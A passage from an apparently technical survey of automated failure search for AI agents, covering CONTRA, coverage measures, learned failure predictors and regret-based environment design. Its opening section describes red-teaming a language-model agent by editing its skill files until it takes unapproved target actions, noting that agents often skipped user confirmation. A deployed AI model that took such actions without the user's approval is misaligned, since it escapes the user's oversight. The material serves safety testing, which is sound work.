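6. Stop if the action happened and the rating is 3 or lower. Otherwise, add the variant to the archive and repeat, for up to 25 rounds and 125 configurations.

The safety rating is there because the judge would otherwise count actions that the user had approved. It also enters the score that steers the search:

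h = log P(target action) × s

P is the probability that the judge assigns to the action having happened, and s is the safety rating. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best possible score is zero. CONTRA then samples configuration i from an archive A with probability

p(i) = λ · 1/|A| + (1 − λ) · exp(γ(hᵢ − h_max)) / Σⱼ exp(γ(hⱼ − h_max))

where h_max is the best score so far. The first term is for exploration and gives every configuration the same small chance. The second term favours high scores, and γ controls how strongly. Nöther and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and γ to 0.4. With three invented configurations in the archive, the formula gives these results:

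| P(target action) | Safety rating | Score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.4 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 4 | −9.2 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 5 | −34.5 | 7% |

Without the exploration term, the last configuration would almost never come up again.

Multiplying the two numbers can make the search keep returning to a configuration where nothing went wrong. Suppose the user approves the action, the judge is 99% sure that it happened, and the safety rating is 5. The score is then −0.05, better than anything in the table. Subtracting the rating instead of multiplying by it would avoid this problem.

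Nöther and colleagues ran CONTRA on the 473 most downloaded skills in a public collection, with 1,590 target actions. It elicited 39.2% of the actions, and at least one action for 75.1% of the skills. A separate judge rated most of the successful configurations as benign. Smaller tests on four other models also had high success rates.

Successful searches took eight rounds and changed 2.5 files on average. Changing only one file elicited 8.3% of the target actions, and most of the rest needed two or three. This is good evidence for building up changes step by step, since a tester who tried each edit alone would have missed most of these failures. More than two-thirds of the successes involved the file of regular chores. While doing those chores, the agent tended not to ask the user for confirmation.

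The 39.2% is the share of searches that succeeded, which can be far higher than the agent's failure rate per run. CONTRA runs each configuration once and stops at the first success. An action with a 0.4% chance of happening on every run, whatever the files contained, would occur in 39% of searches of 125 runs. The average success would then come at about round 12, but it came at round 8, so the search probably did more than repeat runs until one succeeded by chance. A mix of easy and hard target actions could also explain the early successes. Nöther and colleagues compare CONTRA with file scanners and with deliberate attacks, but not with unguided edits to the same files, so their results don't show how much the steering helped.

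### Measuring what a search has covered

A search for new behaviour has to define what counts as new. Fuzzers for ordinary software usually rely on code coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have run. An agent runs much the same code whichever tool its model chooses, so *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looks for new sequences of tool calls instead.

Code coverage is still useful for testing the scaffold. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examines scaffold branches that depend on a language model's behaviour and counts a branch as fully covered if existing tests exercise all its outcomes. The tests fully covered 38% of the branches that handle tool actions but only 18% (9 of 51) of those that handle error recovery. The code that handles failed tool calls is therefore among the least tested.

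*AgentAssay* (2026) defines several measures for the agent as a whole. The simplest is the share of available tools that the agent has called at least once, which treats one trivial call the same as a hundred varied ones. A finer measure is the share of possible paths, where a path is the sequence of actions and tools in a run. Nobody knows how many paths are possible, so the paper borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen:

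estimated paths = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of different paths seen so far, f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Suppose 100 runs of the rebooking agent follow 40 different paths, with 24 seen once and 8 seen twice. The estimate is 40 + 576/16 = 76 paths, so the tests have covered about 53% of the estimated total. When many paths have been seen only once, many more probably remain unseen. However, the formula assumes that the runs are random draws from the same source, which isn't true of a guided search because it changes what it samples as it goes.

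*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) checks whether the tests of a multi-agent system have reached each agent, each permitted or restricted tool, and each route by which one agent can hand work to another. Its benchmarks contain 49 agents and 47 tools, with 403 items to cover in total.

A search can also measure coverage by the environment states it reaches. *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ASA-Fuzz, which uses language models to read a program's source code and decide which variables define its state. The fuzzer then keeps any input that leads to a new state. The case study tests a chess program, not a language-model agent, and defines the state as the position of the pieces. In two hours, ASA-Fuzz reached more than 100,000 different positions, 929 times as many as the standard fuzzer AFL++. AFL++ had slightly higher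 code coverage, probably because it kept reaching the code that rejects illegal moves. A typical AFL++ input made about 3 valid moves, compared with 25 for ASA-Fuzz.

The comparison favours ASA-Fuzz, because that program is designed to increase the number of positions. Yin and colleagues report how many states each fuzzer reached, but not whether any of them triggered the known bug in the chess program. Still, the gap shows that code coverage is a poor measure of progress through a long task.

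A state can be defined to include too much or too little. If the rebooking agent's state includes the exact wording of its emails, almost every run will look new. If it includes only the booking database, the search can't distinguish a run with an honest email from one with a false confirmation. Yin and colleagues call the second problem state aliasing and list it as one reason a search stops making progress, along with poor starting inputs and mutations that no longer produce anything useful.

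### When a search keeps finding the same failure

Once a search gets close to a failure, its score leads it to keep trying similar conditions. After finding that a short list and a shared surname make the rebooking agent fail, it may try the same pair with a two-second delay, then a three-second delay, then a different destination, and report four failures with the same cause.

Using a language model to suggest changes doesn't solve this. Nöther and colleagues found that the model's suggestions had little variety even at a high temperature, the setting that makes output more random, so CONTRA prompts the model for five different ideas in every round. *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025) reports a similar problem with tests of several calls in a row. Tests that a language model wrote on its own covered far fewer pairs of neighbouring calls than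 randomly generated tests did.

In their paper on fault diversity, Mazouni and colleagues use quality diversity, a family of methods that search for many different solutions at once. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides the agent's possible behaviour into a grid. For a simulated moon lander, one axis is where the craft first touches the ground and the other is its vertical speed at that moment. Each cell keeps only the configuration with the lowest reward found so far for that behaviour. MAP-Elites creates new configurations by mutating those in the grid. Because similar landings compete for a single cell, they don't take over the search.

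Another method, Novelty Search, ignores reward and scores a configuration by how far its behaviour is from that of its three nearest neighbours. With 5,000 tests per search, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells of the moon lander's grid than random testing did, and Novelty Search in 138% more. In the two other environments, a two-legged walker and a taxi, neither method covered significantly more kinds of failure than random testing.

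Even the moon lander result depends on how one describes behaviour. The final states of the failed landings were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape. The grid counts these as different failures because it records only the first contact, but an engineer might fix them all with one change.

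The measurements chosen for the description also affect how many failures a search finds. On the walker, Novelty Search found 90% more failures than random testing with one pair of measurements and about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites was more consistent and beat random testing with all four pairs tested, probably because it also uses reward.

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) use a search that keeps an archive of earlier tests and rewards new ones for differing from them. They describe each test by its style, its content and the errors added to it, and the search periodically replaces tests that don't cause failures. In all their case studies, it found fewer failures than other guided searches but more types of failure.

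Whether that trade is good depends on how the tester will use the results. More examples of a known failure can help the tester identify exactly which conditions trigger it. If the tester wants to find out what might go wrong in ordinary use, finding more types of failure is usually more useful, because the search has no information about which conditions are common. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* reflects this preference in its scoring, which counts only unique failures within a fixed number of runs.

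## Search steered by a learned predictor of failure

MDPFuzz and CONTRA run the agent in every configuration they consider, and these runs usually take up most of a search's time and money. Uesato and colleagues calculate that random sampling would take 110,000 runs and 77 hours, on average, to find one fall by their simulated humanoid. A real robot or car would also need a supervisor. For language-model agents, much of the cost comes from model calls. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) put the average cost of testing one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, at $350 to $500. That is up to a dollar a run, so 110,000 runs would cost around $100,000.

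A surrogate estimates f(x), the chance that the agent fails in configuration x, without running the agent. The search scores thousands of configurations with the surrogate and runs the agent only in the few that score highest. A failure counts only if it happens in a real run, so a bad surrogate wastes runs but doesn't add false failures. It can also make the search miss real failures by giving their configurations low scores.

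### Learning from weaker agents

A surrogate has to be trained on examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. The humanoid fell once every 110,000 episodes, so collecting 100 falls would take 11 million episodes, about 40 times as many as it was trained on.

Uesato and colleagues therefore learn from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. The training log records how each episode started and ended. They discard the beginning of the log, when the agent fails very frequently, and train a neural network on the last 200,000 humanoid episodes. The network predicts the probability of failure from the configuration, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions. To test the final agent, the search sets the last two inputs to that agent's values.

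This works if weak and strong agents have trouble with the same configurations. In the simplest case, the failure probability splits into two factors:

f(x, agent) = g(x) · h(agent)

Here g(x) depends only on the configuration and h(agent) only on how fragile the agent is. Suppose an early humanoid falls in 1% of episodes that start upright and 20% of those that start leaning, and the final humanoid falls one-thousandth as often, in 0.001% and 0.02% of episodes. Seeing 100 falls from the leaning pose takes about 500 episodes with the early humanoid and 500,000 with the final one, but the network learns the same g from either set.

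An error in h does no harm, because it multiplies every prediction by the same number. If the network overestimates the final agent's failure rate tenfold, the predictions become 0.01% and 0.2%, and the leaning pose still ranks first. The factor also cancels when a tester uses the predictor to estimate the failure rate by importance sampling. An error in g, however, changes the order. If the network underestimates the risk of the leaning pose, the search may test only upright ones.

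Real agents don't split this neatly. An early humanoid might fall from any leaning pose, while the final one might fall only from a rare twist that the early one never reached. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like those in the log.

They also guard against errors in g. Since an extreme prediction may be wrong, the search draws 10,000 starting poses at random from P, runs the agent in the one with the highest prediction, and draws again, rather than looking for the highest prediction among all possible poses. For the humanoid, the network bases its prediction on the 32 most similar poses in the log. If none of them is close, the prediction moves towards 50%, which is far above the usual risk, so the search also tries poses that the log barely covers.

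Drawing ten times as many poses made the search find failures about 2.4 times as fast, which suggests that the predictor was good enough to rely on more heavily than the researchers did.

A simpler method is to rerun the configurations that caused failures during training. For one of five humanoid agents, this found no failures, probably because the agent had since learned to handle those exact poses.

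### INDAGO

INDAGO, a tool built by Biagiola and Tonella, also learns from the training log, but its classifier receives only the configuration and the outcome. Because the classifier has no information about which version of the agent produced a failure, it treats early and late failures alike. How much of the log is discarded therefore matters more. Biagiola and Tonella tried nine cut-offs and kept the classifier that worked best on held-out episodes.

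| Agent | Start of log discarded | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 50% | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 10% | 62% | 48% |
| Driving | 30% | 25% | 12% |

Precision is the share of flagged configurations that failed, and recall is the share of failures that the classifier flagged. The parking classifier missed five out of six failures, and three out of four configurations it flagged did not fail. Biagiola and Tonella prioritized precision over recall because a false alarm wastes a run, while a missed failure matters little if there are others to find. That is reasonable for failure search, but the search may miss entire kinds of failure.

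INDAGO then searches for configurations with a high predicted risk. Its hill climber starts from a configuration that caused a failure in training, makes several slightly changed copies, scores each with the classifier, moves to the best one and repeats. After 5 seconds, or 30 for driving, it outputs a single configuration for a real run. The alternative, a genetic algorithm, keeps a population of configurations and also combines them, for example by taking the target spot from one parking layout and the parked cars from another.

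The changes can be random, or INDAGO can calculate which one would raise the predicted risk most. It does this using gradients, which measure how a neural network's output responds to a small change in each input. If the gradient is largest for the car's heading and is positive, INDAGO increases the heading. Gradient-guided changes found more failures than random changes in all three environments when the search started from recorded failures, but the results were mixed when it started from random configurations.

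The harder a search pushes up the classifier's score, the more likely it is to reach configurations that the classifier gets wrong. Even in INDAGO's most productive setting for parking, an average of only 27 of 100 proposed configurations made the agent fail.

A classifier also struggles when the log contains hardly any failures. In one experiment, only 17 remained for parking and 13 for driving. Biagiola and Tonella replaced the pass-or-fail label with a measure of how close each run came to failing, such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the road. The search then found more failures for driving and for the humanoid, but not for parking, where the measure was episode length. Perhaps this is because a long episode may only mean that the car started far from its spot.

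### DreamTest

A training log also records every observation, action and reward in each episode, but INDAGO's classifier doesn't use them. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to train a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. The paper's surrogate, DreamTest, uses the world model to play out a whole episode from a configuration, called an imagined episode, without running the simulator or the agent.

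1. Convert the configuration into a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the episode so far.
2. Predict the agent's next action from the hidden state.
3. Update the hidden state using that action, the configuration and some random variation.
4. Feed the new state to five prediction heads, which are small networks with one output each. They predict the next observation, the reward, the agent's next action, the chance that the episode ends now, and the chance that it has failed if it does end now.
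5. Go back to step 2 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches the time limit.

The failure head learns only from the last step of each logged episode, so its prediction means little at a step where the episode is unlikely to end. DreamTest therefore weights each failure prediction by the chance that the episode ends at that step. If dₜ is the predicted chance of ending at step t for an episode that is still running, and yₜ is the failure prediction, then

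score = Σ yₜ · dₜ · (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₜ₋₁)

The last step receives whatever probability is left over. With invented figures for a three-step parking episode, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Chance of ending, if still running | Chance of ending at this step | Failure prediction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 0.8 | 0.360 |
| 3 | the rest | 45% | 0.1 | 0.045 |
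| Score | | | | 0.425 |

Because of the random variation, the same configuration can lead to different imagined episodes, and DreamTest averages the score over several of them.

Xu and colleagues measure prediction quality by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. They rank the configurations by score and compute precision and recall at each point down the list. AUPRC is roughly the average precision at the points where a failure appears. If two of ten configurations fail and they rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first failure and 2/4 at the second, so AUPRC is about 0.75. A perfect ranking gets an AUPRC of 1, and a random ranking gets about the base rate, the share of configurations that fail. An AUPRC can therefore only be interpreted relative to the base rate.

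| Environment and outcomes | Base rate | DreamTest | Best of five earlier surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, from the log | 0.026 | 0.156 | 0.074 |
| Parking, re-run | 0.014 | 0.120 | 0.061 |
| Humanoid, from the log | 0.070 | 0.210 | 0.178 |
| Humanoid, re-run | 0.066 | 0.198 | 0.177 |
| Driving, from the log | 0.115 | 0.393 | 0.263 |
| Driving, re-run | 0.128 | 0.422 | 0.304 |

DreamTest has the highest average in every row, although its lead on the humanoid is small enough to be due to chance. On parking, it is six to nine times better than a random ranking, but most of the configurations it ranks highly still don't make the agent fail. The parking figures are noisy because each test set contains only about 14 failures by the final agent.

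The re-run rows are included because each logged outcome comes from whichever version of the agent was training at the time. Xu and colleagues re-ran 4,547 of the parking configurations with the final agent. It passed in 71 of the roughly 118 where the log recorded a failure, and failed in 20 where an earlier version had passed. Those 20 made up nearly a third of its failures. Biagiola and Tonella list only the other two simulators as non-deterministic, so these changes probably come from training rather than chance. The re-run scores show that a weaker agent's failures are still a useful guide to the final agent's.

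Playing out the episode helps most when the outcome depends on what happens along the way. When Xu and colleagues predicted failure directly from the world model's encoding of the configuration, AUPRC on the logged outcomes fell from 0.393 to 0.177 for driving and from 0.156 to 0.121 for parking. AUPRC hardly changed for the humanoid, probably because the starting positions and speeds of its joints largely determine whether it falls. The rebooking agent is probably more like the car, since a short list does harm only if the agent makes that lookup and relies on the list.

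A world model takes between 20 minutes and an hour to train, and a group of ten can then rank 3,000 configurations in about 30 seconds. Running those configurations in the simulator, at 30 seconds each, would take 25 hours. The score is useful only for ranking, because Xu and colleagues trained the model on extra failures. This distorts the scores, so averaging them over P would not give the failure rate.

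### Predicting the failures of language-model agents

All three designs were developed on agents trained in a simulator. To apply them to a language-model agent, a tester would need a log of many runs, a numerical description of each configuration, and an agent that doesn't change every month.

The log is the hardest part to obtain. Reinforcement learning produces thousands of recorded episodes as a by-product, but a company that builds its rebooking agent on someone else's model gets no such log. Runs by other agents might be a substitute. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied seven models on SWE-bench Verified and scored each issue by the share of 16 other models that failed it. This score had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that the issue in a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than the issue in a randomly chosen successful run about 92% of the time,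 compared with 50% for guessing.

Shi and Assunção also analysed repeated runs by two Llama models. Issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and run-to-run chance for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better on particular issues, so g was nearly the same for both. This result favours the weaker-agent approach, but two models from one family may share more weaknesses than most pairs do, and the study varied the task, not the conditions around it.

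The score also requires 16 models to attempt an issue first, so it can't rate a new one. Ge and colleagues predict difficulty from a description instead. They use item response theory, a method from exam research in which the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

When failures are rare, the chance of failure is approximately e^difficulty · e^(−ability), which has the same form as the g(x) · h(agent) of Uesato and colleagues. Ge and colleagues describe each task using a language model's grades on 15 features, such as how easy a solution is to verify, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. On tasks left out of the training data, their predictor had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.718 for a baseline that uses only each agent's average success rate. Some of the gain came from the reference solution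 and the tests, which have no obvious equivalent for an environment condition such as a slow server.

AUROC can be misleading when it is computed across many agents, as the baseline's 0.718 shows. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) collected results from 17 benchmarks and found that giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often. That score comes entirely from h, which doesn't help choose configurations for one agent. They therefore measured how well predicted difficulty matched the real order of tasks within each benchmark, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The predictor scored 0.399, and 0.225 on benchmarks it had not trained on. *Messier* (2026), which describes a shared log of agent results, likewise finds that much of the apparent signal comes from knowing which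 benchmark a task belongs to.

Krsteski and Meyer estimate that these predictions take 4 million tokens for 100 tasks, compared with 100 million for running each task ten times. But the 0.225 result is the relevant one for a tester looking for an unfamiliar kind of failure, and there the ranking is only a little better than random.

Environment conditions may be easier to describe than tasks because delay, list length and record age are already numbers, though the content of a reply is harder to put into numbers without losing something important. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) reports an error of this kind in a surrogate that replaced the language model in a simulation of interacting agents. The surrogate used only numerical descriptors of what the other agents were doing, and in some group situations it predicted that an agent would stay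 put when the language model acted. The researchers had to revise the surrogate to distinguish these situations before testing it on 44 new runs.

Two other projects are closer to the designs above. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) forecasts which changes in lighting, background or object position will make a robot perform worse. It edits the robot's recorded observations to show the new condition and measures how abnormal they look compared with the training data, so it needs no hardware runs in those conditions. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a world model to forecast whether a language-model agent's proposed action will fail in a text environment. This resembles a single step of DreamTest because it forecasts the result of one action rather than a whole run.

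Even a perfect surrogate could not predict the outcome of every run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that knowing how often an agent fails each task gives an AUROC of up to 0.945 across all runs, but exactly 0.5 among repeated runs of one task. This doesn't hinder a search, which needs only f(x), but it does mean that a tester can't save much of the budget by abandoning runs that start badly. Programs that monitor the early part of a run reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 among runs of the same task, while stopping early became worthwhile at about 0.84.

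Frequent updates to the agent are another problem. Ge and colleagues give the model and the scaffold separate ability scores, so they can predict results for new combinations of the two, but not for a model or scaffold missing from their data. In failure search, a missing ability score wouldn't matter if an update changed only h, because the old ranking of configurations would still hold. But if the update removes some weaknesses and adds others, g changes too, and the tester needs new runs before trusting the surrogate again.

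## Unsupervised environment design in reinforcement learning

The searches described so far test an agent without changing it. In unsupervised environment design, the agent also trains on the configurations that the search finds, and the search then looks for new ones to suit the improved agent. This turns the search for failures into a curriculum. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the field in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Researchers in the field call a configuration a level, such as the layout of a maze or the shape of a race track, and they call the program that chooses levels a generator.

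Unsupervised environment design aims to produce a better agent rather than a list of failures. But like any failure search, its environment generator has to tell hard configurations from impossible ones.

### Why low return is a bad target

An obvious approach is to pick the level where the agent earns the lowest return. Suppose there are three to choose from.

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
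|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A generator that minimises the agent's return keeps picking impossible levels, however good the agent becomes. A generator can instead maximise regret, which is the best return achievable in a level minus the return the agent obtains there. It then picks hard but solvable levels, where the agent has the most to gain.

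Dennis and colleagues compared minimising return with maximising regret in a simulated one-legged hopper. A second network pushed on the hopper's joints, and the researchers limited its strength to a fraction of the hopper's for the first 300 rounds of training. After they lifted the limit, a network that minimised return drove the hopper's reward to zero for the rest of training, while one that maximised regret kept the task feasible.

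Regret can also be highest on the easiest level that the agent fails. If an agent gets more reward for finishing sooner, the best possible return is higher on a short maze than on a long one, so failing a short maze produces more regret. As the agent learns to solve the short mazes, the generator has to produce harder ones.

### PAIRED

The best possible return on a new level is unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to improve, the adversary builds the levels, and the antagonist is the second agent, which is allied with the adversary.

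1. The adversary builds a level piece by piece. In a maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then one block at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes on the level.
3. The program estimates the regret from their returns.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three networks update, and the loop starts again.

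The estimate is

regret ≈ antagonist's highest return − protagonist's average return

If the antagonist earns 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 and the protagonist earns 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate is the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average, or 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. On an impossible level, both agents earn nothing, so the adversary earns nothing either. The same happens on a solvable level that is too hard for the antagonist, so PAIRED can miss real weaknesses.

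In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches one, and the adversary and antagonist couldn't do better by changing together either, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy, which makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible.

A policy that minimizes worst-case regret solves every solvable level, provided that some single policy can do so and that success and failure have clearly different returns. For example, if success earns between 0.8 and 1 and failure earns between 0 and 0.1, a policy that solves every solvable level has a regret of at most 0.2 on any level. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 on that level, so it can't minimize worst-case regret.

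However, training may never reach an equilibrium, and in tests PAIRED's agents fell far short of solving every solvable level. On mazes that a person had designed to be difficult, they succeeded in 40% of attempts at one maze and 18% at another. Agents trained on levels chosen to minimize their return succeeded in 10% of attempts at the first maze and none at the second, and agents trained on random levels solved neither.

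Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, looked into why. The adversary must choose more than 169 settings for a maze before it gets any reward, so it can't easily learn which choices mattered, and it tends to settle on a narrow range of designs. In a car racing game, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and never caught up. The adversary then built simpler and simpler tracks, because the antagonist still did much better on them. After 5 million steps, the protagonist couldn't drive a simple round track.

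PAIRED measures the performance gap between two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist. In the racing game, that gap stayed wide on very easy levels. Mediratta and colleagues improved the results by rewarding more varied behaviour and by training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist.

### Replaying and mutating levels

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) works without a learned generator. It draws levels at random, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in an archive. The agent then trains on levels from the archive, and PLR updates the estimates as the agent improves.

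*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) changed which levels PLR uses for training. The original version trained the agent on both new random levels and archived ones. The robust version runs the agent on random levels only to score those levels, and trains it only on the archive. According to the paper's theory, less training can help because training on random levels pushes the agent towards doing well on typical levels at the expense of the worst ones. In the racing game, the robust version trained on half as much data and still did significantly better on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. In mazes, both versions of PLR overtook PAIRED in less than a tenth of the training.

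PLR has no antagonist, so it estimates regret from the agent's value function, a network that predicts how much return the agent will earn from its current state. Researchers commonly use one of two scores:

- Positive value loss is the average amount by which a run turned out better than the value function predicted. Steps where it turned out worse count as zero.
- Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, is the highest return the agent has ever had on the level minus the predicted return, averaged over the run. If the agent once earned 0.9 and the average prediction is 0.3, the score is 0.6.

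Random draws rarely produce a complicated level, and PLR can't build on the good ones it finds. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds mutation to PLR. ACCEL starts with simple levels, such as empty rooms, makes a few random edits to levels that the agent has just trained on, and keeps the edited levels that score high. Like MDPFuzz, it assumes that a small change to a troublesome configuration usually produces another troublesome one.

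These tests supported the assumption. In mazes far larger than any in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53% of attempts and PLR's in 25%. On a two-legged walker, ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible score, almost three times PLR's result. On the hardest terrain, ACCEL succeeded in only 12% of attempts and PLR in 1%.

### Regret that training can't remove

A generator that maximises regret can choose unhelpful training environments even when it measures regret exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze where the goal is on the left or the right and the agent can't see which. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn −1. Guessing earns 0 on average, so the regret stays at 1 no matter how long the agent trains. In ordinary mazes, reaching the goal earns at most 0.9, so regret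 can't exceed 0.9. The generator will therefore choose T-mazes almost every time, and the agent will hardly practise the mazes it could learn to solve.

The same effect appears in a game with 64 levers, where the correct lever gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −1. The agent can see which lever is correct on some levels but not on others, and the hidden levels have rewards and penalties ten times as large. Guessing on a hidden level earns about −9.7 on average and the correct lever earns 10, so the regret is about 19.7. On a visible level, regret is never more than 2. PLR, using exact regret, trained almost entirely on hidden levels. The agent learned to guess as well as possible on those levels, but it also failed on levels where it could see the correct lever.

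Beukman and colleagues' remedy is ReMiDi. It runs the regret search for a fixed time, then sets aside every level that the agent can't tell apart from those already used, and searches the rest. Training on the new levels doesn't change the agent's behaviour in the earlier situations. With ReMiDi, the agent always chose the correct lever when it was visible. Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to expose the problem. They note that it rarely caused trouble in earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are inexact.

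A failure search that maximizes regret could easily select cases that no agent can reliably solve. Suppose two passengers named Okafor have bookings on the same flight, and nothing the rebooking agent can look up shows which of them is writing. An agent that guessed the right booking would succeed, so the regret is high, although no agent could do better than guess. PAIRED's estimate of regret makes this worse because it uses the antagonist's highest return, which a single lucky guess can raise. A tester can avoid the problem by giving the antagonist the same information as the agent being tested and averaging the antagonist's returns.

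### What the usual estimates measure

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested in *No Regrets* whether positive value loss and MaxMC identify levels where the agent can improve. They used a simulated robot that navigates with a laser range sensor, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved, and compared each level's scores with the robot's success rate. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to give higher scores to levels the robot had already mastered. Positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that many mastered levels still got high scores. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that these problems come from the value function, because a robot that sees only part of its surroundings can't predict its return well.

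They propose a simpler score, called learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p)

Sampling For Learnability scores each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level rather than the overall failure rate it stands for elsewhere. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. The method runs the agent on about 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. After 50 updates it draws a fresh set.

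Most earlier studies tested agents on a few levels that people had designed. Rutherford and colleagues instead draw 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each and select the worst fraction, such as the worst 1%. They then rerun the agent on those levels and report only the new results, because an agent can score badly on a level by chance. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every level would score 6 out of 10 or less on about 128 of the 10,000, so without the rerun its success rate on the worst 1% would appear to be 60% or lower.

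On the robot task, all the methods did about equally well on average, but Sampling For Learnability did better on the worst levels. The only method to match it used the failure rate, 1 − p, as its score and drew only solvable levels, where that score is close to true regret. When the same method could draw any level, it did poorly because it selected mostly impossible ones. Maximising the failure rate therefore works if impossible configurations are removed first.

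Learnability is a poor score for a tester. A solvable configuration in which the rebooking agent always fails scores 0, the same as one in which it never fails. The method also needs many runs per level and assumes that each run either succeeds or fails and that the environment has no randomness.

### Building a level during the run

Mazes with a locked door are a harder case for all these methods. Only a few random layouts require the agent to fetch the key, because in most it can walk around the door. Random sampling is even less likely to produce a layout that requires the key when the maze is larger.

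*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) returns to using a learned generator. Its generator, DEGen, builds only the parts of the level the agent sees, as the agent sees them. DEGen can receive a reward for each part, so it is much more likely than PAIRED's adversary to learn which choices caused trouble.

They also replace the estimate of regret. Positive value loss is highest where the agent does better than expected, which is an odd way to look for weaknesses, and MaxMC needs at least one good run, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. Their score, maximised negative advantage, looks for moments when a run goes wrong. For a stretch of several steps it computes

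estimate = highest outlook during the stretch − outlook at the end

The outlook is the reward collected so far in the stretch plus the value function's prediction for the rest of the run. If the agent collects no reward during the stretch and the predictions are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, because the agent reached a position with a predicted value of 0.8 and then lost most of that value. The full score averages these estimates over stretches of different lengths, starting at every step of the run.

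An overly optimistic value function could give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This rule is crude because it also discards solvable levels that the agent always fails.

In 13×13 mazes with a key, agents trained with DEGen did best on the test levels. PLR did extremely poorly with either of the older scores but came second with the new score. Sampling For Learnability also did poorly, perhaps because it uses only the final result of each run. DEGen's lead grew when the training mazes were 17×17 and 21×21. But training with DEGen took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL, and DEGen requires knowledge of which settings affect what the agent is about to see.

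It is often easy to know what a language-model agent has not yet seen. The rebooking agent sees nothing of the booking database until it makes a call, so a generator could decide what each reply contains when the agent makes that call. The generator would have to keep later replies consistent with earlier ones.

### Language models as generators

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, apply the idea to a language-model agent. The agent and the generator both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The generator writes batches of tasks, each with a prompt, descriptions of the tools and a way to check the answer. The agent attempts them, and the generator's reward depends on the agent's success rate p̂ over the batch:

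reward = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

The reward is highest when the agent solves half the tasks, and β sets how quickly it falls on either side. This is another form of learnability, p(1 − p), which equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)² and so also peaks at one half.

Across five benchmarks, the average score rose from 33.0 for the original model to 53.6. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, where the score rose from 14.2 to 54.5. Guo and colleagues split those tasks into single steps, so 54.5% is not the share of whole tasks that the agent completed. On a travel-planning benchmark, the score rose only from 14.3 to 16.6.

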